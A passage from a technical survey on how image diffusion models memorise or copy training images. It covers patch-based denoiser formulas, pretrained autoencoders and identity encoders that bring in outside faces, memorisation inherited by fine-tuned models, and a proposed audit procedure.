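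Near the edge of the picture, real networks have rough information about position, and Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the formula to account for this. They then gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The only quantity they took from the trained networks was the patch size at each step, which shrank from most of the picture at the start to less than about 5 pixels near the end. They measured the fit by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. For small convolutional networks trained on digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96. For one of the two CelebA networks, the formula fit better when it used only patches from the same position in the training images, probably because eyes and mouths occur in similar places in every portrait.

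The formula even predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop separately, so nothing ensures that the number of legs is right.

The fit is weaker for networks with attention, a component that lets distant parts of an image influence one another. On 100 CIFAR-10 samples from such a network, the patch formula had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser. The patch formula therefore explains a good deal about this network, though its advantage over the exact denoiser is smaller than 0.77 alone might suggest. Where the formula produced a loose mosaic, the network often produced a recognisable object on a smoother background.

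*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) cites evidence from Lukoianov and colleagues that locality arises mainly from correlations in the training images, not from the network's design. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a denoiser learns to rely on them even if it can use the whole picture. That would help explain why Wang and colleagues found agreement between convolutional networks and transformers, which are built around attention. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the linear denoiser described above predicts trained networks better than several recent formulas based on the exact denoiser. Adding locality calculated from the data to Kamb and Ganguli's formula gives the best predictions so far.

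Earlier patch formulas gave every pixel inside a patch equal weight and ignored everything outside it. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, let the weights vary gradually, which brought the predictions closer to the networks' outputs. However, they fitted the weights to a trained network, so the closer match is partly due to the fitting and not only to a better explanation.

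Kadkhodaie and colleagues described the bedrooms pieced together from 100 photographs as a type of memorisation, while Kamb and Ganguli describe the same kind of process as creativity. Whether such a mosaic is a new image depends partly on the size of the pieces. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels might show part of an edge or a bit of sky, and many unrelated photographs contain something almost identical. A patch that covers a quarter of the picture might contain a whole face or a logo, which would be a copy under the object-based definition of Somepalli and colleagues. If the patch covers the whole picture, the method becomes the exact denoiser again and only reproduces training images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives the same limit for models that generate tokens, and adds that small training sets also weaken the effect.

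Small patches could also explain why models trained on separate sets agree. Two sets of 100,000 portraits contain almost the same patches, so models trained on either set would make similar mosaics. The patches differ more when each set has only 100 bedroom photographs, and each model's mosaics can then be traced to the photographs it learned from.

An auditor could also use a reference set of held-out photographs here, by trying to rebuild both those photographs and the model's outputs from patches of the training images. If patches of a given size fit the outputs much better than they fit the held-out photographs, the model is probably reusing particular pieces of its training images. If they fit both equally well, being able to assemble an output from training patches is no evidence of copying, because photographs that were not in the training set can be assembled the same way.

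## Pretrained autoencoders and other parts that bring in outside images

The experiments with two models assume that each model learned only from its own training images. This is often untrue of latent diffusion models. A research group may train the diffusion part on one collection of portraits but take the autoencoder from another group, which trained it on different photographs. If the model then produces the face of someone outside the portrait collection, the resemblance may be a coincidence, or some part of the model may have learned that face from other images.

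Reusing an autoencoder saves a lot of computation, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) names as an advantage of the design. The paper compares several generators of celebrity portraits trained on CelebA-HQ, but the autoencoders in that comparison were trained on OpenImages, a public collection of everyday photographs. A search for matches in CelebA-HQ alone would have missed the autoencoders' training images.

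### The training images of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders* describes three versions of the Stable Diffusion autoencoder. The original, marked "as used in SD", was trained on OpenImages. The company then trained the decoder further on an equal mix of LAION-Aesthetics and LAION-Humans, an unreleased set of pictures of people that it included to improve the reconstruction of faces. It left the encoder unchanged, so users can put a new decoder into an existing model.

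The table shows how accurately each version rebuilds 256 × 256 pixel images. PSNR measures pixel accuracy and equals −20 · log₁₀ of the pixel distance defined by Carlini and colleagues. A distance of 0.1 gives a PSNR of 20, and 0.05 gives 26. COCO is a standard collection of everyday scenes. The second column is calculated from the number of training steps and the 192 images per step.

| Version | LAION images in fine-tuning, counting repeats | PSNR on COCO | PSNR on LAION-Aesthetics |
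|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| First fine-tuned decoder | 60 million | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| Second fine-tuned decoder | 114 million | 24.5 | 27.3 |

These versions are easy to confuse. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) calls the second fine-tuned version the standard autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1, although Stability AI gives that role to the original. An auditor should check which file a model loads, because only the fine-tuned decoders were trained on LAION-Humans.

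### How outside faces could get in

The argument that a decoder brings in outside faces has three premises:

1. The decoder learned from photographs of people outside the declared training set.
2. It stores something specific to those people, beyond general knowledge of what faces look like.
3. The diffusion part generates codes that bring this out.

If all three hold, the finished model can produce the faces of people whose photographs its diffusion part never received.

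Stability AI's page confirms the first premise for the fine-tuned decoders. We can also safely assume it for the original, because everyday photographs like those in OpenImages often include people.

There is less reason to think the decoder stores individual faces. During training, it receives a code that already describes the photograph, so it has to supply only what the code leaves out. A diffusion model has to produce the whole picture from noise, so storing a photograph helps it far more. The decoder still has to add some detail, because Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoders partly with a GAN-style discriminator, which penalises blurred pictures. If the code does not determine the shape of a tooth, the decoder has to make up a shape rather than blur it.

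The reconstruction scores suggest that this added detail is mostly general. The second fine-tuned decoder scored 1.3 higher than the original on LAION-Aesthetics and 1.1 higher on COCO, which was not in the fine-tuning mix. These gains correspond to about 26% and 22% less squared error. If the decoder had mostly learned particular LAION pictures, it would have improved much less on COCO. Larger training sets also leave less room for storing individual pictures. In the latent recovery tests described earlier, the autoencoder AEGAN reconstructed its training portraits hardly any better than held-out ones once it was trained on enough of them. However, these results are averages, and a decoder could still store a few photographs that appeared many times in its training data.

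A direct test of whether the decoder stores individual faces would compare how well it restores the faces of people in its training data with how well it restores those of other people from the same source. Rombach and colleagues, Stability AI, and Rao and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their work leaves the question open.

### How much of a face the code determines

The third premise depends on how much the decoder has to add to the code. Stable Diffusion's encoder divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each square with four numbers. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 squares, or 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608 pixel values. If a face fills the picture, the code determines most of its features.

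A face 64 pixels wide gets only 8 by 8 squares, or 256 numbers. The ratio of pixels to numbers is the same, but an eye, which is about a fifth of the width of a face, spans about six squares in the large face and fewer than two in the small one. The decoder has to supply more of the small eye's shape. A hobbyist tutorial, Stable Diffusion Art's *How to use VAE to improve eyes and faces*, reports that replacing the decoder improved the eyes in some pictures, especially when the faces were small. This is one user's impression, but it is what we would expect.

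We cannot tell whether a small face keeps its identity by counting the numbers used to encode it. In principle, 33 binary digits are enough to distinguish eight billion people, and 256 numbers can hold far more than that. But the encoder learned to preserve the general appearance of a picture, not the identity of the people in it. One could measure how much identity survives by encoding and decoding faces of several sizes and running a face recogniser on the results.

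Newer autoencoders leave less for the decoder to fill in. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which describes Stable Diffusion 3, reports that storing more numbers per square makes reconstructions much more accurate, and it uses 16 per square. With squares of the same size, the small face would be stored as 1,024 numbers.

A portrait generator produces codes like those of its own training portraits. When the face is large, the decoder could turn such a code into the face of someone outside that training set only if the code already described a very similar person. The decoder is therefore least likely to introduce an outside face in the large portraits that most face generators make, and more likely to do so in small faces in the background of a scene.

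### How the decoder affects what the diffusion part memorises

Rao and colleagues studied a related question: whether the decoder influences which training images the diffusion part memorises. They measured how strongly the decoder reacts to small changes in the code. If a small change dz in a code z changes the picture by dx, then

‖dx‖² = dzᵀ G(z) dz, where G(z) = JᵀJ

and J lists how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. The square root of the determinant of G(z) is what they call the distortion at z. It is the product of the factors by which the decoder stretches different directions. If a code had only two numbers and the decoder stretched one direction by 5 and the other by 2, the distortion would be 10. For real decoders, they used the 20 largest factors.

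One study sorted training and held-out images into four groups by distortion and ran a membership test in each group. On CIFAR-10, where distortion varies widely, the test was much better at identifying training images with high distortion. The test's performance differed little between groups on CelebA, where distortion is nearly uniform.

They also applied the idea to the individual numbers in a code, discarding the 40% that affected the picture least before calculating the membership score. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of training images detected from 11.1% to 17.0% on CelebA and from 3.9% to 7.8% on ImageNet. Discarding a random 40% made little difference. The supplement to *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* reports a more extreme test on part of ImageNet, using only a tenth of the numbers. The AUC was 0.66 with the tenth that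 affected the picture most and 0.55, close to guessing, with the tenth that affected it least.

The decoder is thus connected with what the diffusion part memorises, although it isn't used in training that part. The reason is less certain. Fine detail may explain some of the effect, because images with high distortion tend to contain more of it, with a correlation of 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the encoder may also have encoded the training images differently from the held-out ones, because Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the same images as the diffusion part. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because it used Stability AI's autoencoder.

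None of this shows that outside faces appear in the generated images, because the membership tests used only images that the diffusion part was trained on and held-out images from the same collection.

### What a pretrained part does to tests for copying

A search for copies covers too few images if it includes only the declared training set. If the decoder reproduced a face from OpenImages, the auditor would find no match and count the picture as new.

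The relabelling test remains exact, but it does not cover the whole model. Suppose the developers randomly divide a portrait collection into training and held-out images and use an autoencoder that someone else had already trained. The autoencoder cannot depend on the division, so it treats both sets alike on average. A low p-value still shows that the diffusion part depends on its training images. But if the decoder copies faces from OpenImages, the test cannot detect it, because those faces are in neither set.

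The autoencoder may also have been trained on some of the portraits held out from the diffusion model, because FFHQ and OpenImages both consist of photographs from Flickr. If it reconstructs those portraits unusually well, a test based on reconstruction errors will show too small a gap between training and held-out images.

A face can seem memorised even if no part of the model was trained on it. The original autoencoder's PSNR of 23.4 on COCO corresponds to a typical pixel distance of about 0.07, well within the 0.15 that Carlini and colleagues allowed for a copy. Encoding and decoding an ordinary photograph, without using the diffusion part, would therefore usually produce a "copy" by that rule. For the same reason, a search for the code that best rebuilds a photograph can succeed even if the model hasn't memorised it.

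### When two models share their pretraining

The test of Kadkhodaie and colleagues compares two models that have no training images in common. If both models use the same autoencoder, however, they share the images it was trained on. A detail stored in the decoder could then appear in both models' pictures, and the match would look like evidence that both had learned it from the population.

Giving each model its own autoencoder does not solve the problem, because two separately trained encoders generally give the same face different codes. The same starting noise would then no longer lead to the same picture. The same difficulty rules out the test for GANs. It would be better to train one autoencoder on a third set of images that does not overlap with either model's training set, and to test that autoencoder separately.

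Fine-tuned models share much more than an autoencoder. In *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models*, Bourou, Castaño Segade and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to generate microscope images of cells from very small collections, in most cases about 100 images per condition. To check for memorisation, they fine-tuned pairs of models on separate subsets of a collection of breast cancer cell images, then generated images from the same noise with both models in each pair.

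When Bourou and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10 images each, all four of their methods tended to reproduce the training images. With 50 images per model, two of the methods began to produce similar pictures from both models, and those pictures were less like the training images. Bourou and colleagues took this as a sign of generalisation. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained models from scratch, 1,000 portraits per model were not enough to produce this change.

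The two methods that did well change the original model least. One of them, LoRA, keeps each table of weights W fixed and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BAᵀ

where B and A are narrow tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A have four columns each, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The other method, SVDiff, adjusts even fewer.

Both models in a pair therefore stay close to the same starting point, so their pictures may agree because of what Stable Diffusion 2 had learned from LAION rather than what they learned from 50 cell images. The other two methods, which adjusted either all the weights or all the attention-layer weights, continued to generalise poorly as the number of images grew. This would be expected if the agreement came from the shared starting point, but it also fits Bourou and colleagues' interpretation, because a method that adjusts fewer weights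 has less room to store training images. Cell images may also vary less than portraits, so a model may need fewer of them to generalise.

Running the unmodified Stable Diffusion 2 with the same noise and prompts would help show why the fine-tuned models agree. If its pictures already have the same layout, the shared starting point explains much of the agreement. Low similarity to the 50 training images does not settle the question, because similarity would also be low if both models reproduced something from LAION.

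### Real faces from an identity encoder

The clearest measured case of outside faces comes from the identity encoder used in some generators of synthetic faces. This encoder is a face recogniser that turns a photograph into an embedding, and the generator then produces pictures of a person who matches the embedding. Borsukiewicz and colleagues distinguish between leakage from the generator's training photographs and leakage through the information that specifies whose face to produce.

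CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, and its identity encoder on WebFace4M. Its Scaled Overlap for identities is 44.4 with CASIA-WebFace but 93.3 with WebFace4M. The level expected from natural resemblance is 50. The table compares CemiFace with the other synthetic datasets.

| Synthetic dataset | Part with a link to WebFace4M | Scaled Overlap with WebFace4M, identities |
|---|---|---|
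| CemiFace | Identity encoder | 93.3 |
| IDiff-Face | None | 47.6 |
| DCFace | Identity encoder | 45.3 |
| IDNet | None | 44.9 |
| SFace2 | None | 42.4 |
| SynFace | None | 39.1 |
| Digi2Real | Generator | 20.4 |
| SynMulti-PIE | None | 18.1 |
| HyperFace | Generator and identity encoder | 14.2 |

Searching only the generator's training set would have missed this leak. But the table suggests that training an identity encoder on a collection is not enough to bring in its faces. DCFace and HyperFace also have such a link, and neither scores higher than IDiff-Face, which has none.

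Real photographs may have influenced CemiFace's published images more directly. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that images 51 to 55 of each synthetic person were copies of a real photograph that the makers had used to specify that person's identity. The generator therefore seems to have received embeddings of real people as input. If so, the resemblance need not come from anything stored in the weights of either part.

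The real photographs left in the dataset account for little of the identity score. Without them, Borsukiewicz and colleagues report scores of 0.89 for identities and 0.49 for images, evidently on a scale from 0 to 1, so 89 and 49 on the usual scale. This reading fits the published image score of 53.7, because if 50 of every 55 images average 49 and the five real photographs score 100, the overall average is 53.6. The real photographs therefore explain why the image score is above 50, but even without them the synthetic people are much closer to real people than different real people are to each other.

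They also found that a single real person dominated the ten closest photographs in WebFace4M for 4.4% of CemiFace's images, compared with at most 0.7% for the other datasets. This difference is harder to interpret because the copied photographs, which make up 9% of CemiFace, could account for all of it.

### Copies that come with the starting weights

A fine-tuned model can also inherit memorised images from the model it started from. A member of the public made RealisticVision 5.1 by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, a continuation of version 1.4. Majhi and Bagchi applied their single-image audit to all three models, with separate controls for each.

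| Model | Images certified (of 61) | Also certified for version 1.4 | Median similarity to the 61 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36 | – | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 35 | 32 | 0.24 |
| RealisticVision 5.1 | 30 | 29 | 0.18 |

Of RealisticVision's 30 images, 29 are also among the 36 for version 1.4. If the 30 were a random selection from the 61, we would expect an overlap of about 18. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but some pictures are easier to memorise than others, so two models trained separately on LAION might also copy many of the same ones. In their main text, Majhi and Bagchi say the copies may have come with the weights, but in an appendix they state that RealisticVision did inherit its memorisation from the model it started from.

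RealisticVision most likely inherited these memorised pictures from the model it was fine-tuned from. Otherwise, its maker's fine-tuning collection would have to contain nearly all of them, often enough for the model to memorise them. The falling similarity also fits inheritance, since further training on other images should gradually weaken earlier memorisation. An auditor who searched only the fine-tuning images would probably find none of the copied pictures.

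### An audit that covers every part

These problems call for four controls: a test of the autoencoder on its own, a search set that covers every part's training images, an autoencoder retrained on the declared data, and a twin model that works directly on pixels. Suppose a group trains a portrait generator on FFHQ with an autoencoder that learned from OpenImages. One audit can combine the controls as follows:

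1. List the training images of every part, including any text or identity encoder and the model that supplied the starting weights.
2. Divide the portraits at random into a training set T and a held-out set H of equal size. From OpenImages, take equal numbers of faces that the autoencoder learned from (O) and faces that it did not (U). Remove near-duplicates between the four sets.
3. Encode and decode some portraits from H without using the diffusion part, and check whether this moves them towards the faces in O.
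4. Test the diffusion part on its own by comparing its loss on the codes of T and H.
5. Generate pictures and find the closest match to each in T and H together, then in O and U together.
6. If O supplies more matches than U, repeat the comparison with a retrained autoencoder or with a pixel-space twin.

For the third step, let A(x) be the portrait x after encoding and decoding, and let s(x, O) be the similarity between x and the closest face in O. The pull of the autoencoder towards its own training faces is the average of

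[ s(A(x), O) − s(x, O) ] − [ s(A(x), U) − s(x, U) ]

The second bracket corrects for the autoencoder's slight smoothing of faces, which could make them more similar to all other faces. If encoding and decoding raises the average similarity from 0.30 to 0.34 for O and from 0.30 to 0.33 for U, the pull is only 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01. Repeating the measurement with faces 256, 128 and 64 pixels wide would test whether the decoder adds more detail from outside images when the code holds less information. These codes come from real photographs, so the fifth step is still needed to find out what happens with generated codes.

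In the fourth step, the auditor should test many noise levels. Sesmat and colleagues derived where the gap between training and held-out data should be largest for a simple linear model with bell-shaped codes. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ₀ and the codes have one of σ₁, the peak is at

λ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

where λ is the share of the image in the mixture. With equal spreads the peak is at 0.5, but if the codes are twice as spread out as the noise, it is at 0.2. A noise level that works well with one autoencoder may therefore miss the gap with another.

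The fifth step separates the two sources of copying. More matches in T than in H suggest copying by the diffusion part. The diffusion part received neither O nor U, so more matches in O than in U suggest copying by the autoencoder. If the autoencoder adds nothing specific to O, each of these two sets should supply about half of their combined matches, and relabelling the faces in O and U shows how far from half the result could be by chance. This test is exact only if O and U were split at random. For an existing autoencoder, the auditor has to rely on the official division of OpenImages, whose parts may differ in other ways.

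Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with one trained only on T tests that explanation. If the excess in O disappears, the pretrained autoencoder was probably the source. Rao and colleagues show that retraining is practical for small pictures. They trained a CelebA autoencoder on 30,000 portraits of 64 by 64 pixels and held out another 30,000. However, the retrained autoencoder may overfit T, as AEGAN did with few images, so it needs its own comparison of T and H.

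A pixel-space twin has no autoencoder. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models place objects in the right positions, comparing models trained directly on pixels with models trained on codes from the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The same properties of the training data predicted success in both cases. They did not measure copying, so their result does not show that an autoencoder leaves copying unchanged.

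The twin also learns at a different speed. On ImageNet, Rombach and colleagues found that after two million training steps, their pixel-space model had an FID 38 points worse than a latent model of the same size. Copying depends on training time, so a difference in copying after equal numbers of steps could come from how far each model has progressed rather than from the autoencoder. A better comparison matches the two models on image quality at several points during training.

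If the portrait generator uses one of Stability AI's fine-tuned decoders, nobody outside the company can assemble a complete O, because LAION-Humans is unreleased. An outsider can still decode the same generated codes with the original decoder, which was not trained on LAION-Humans. If a face matches a real person only with the fine-tuned decoder, that decoder supplied the details that produced the match. That decoder may make all faces sharper, though, so the auditor should check whether similarity to comparable people outside LAION rises by the same amount with the fine-tuned decoder.
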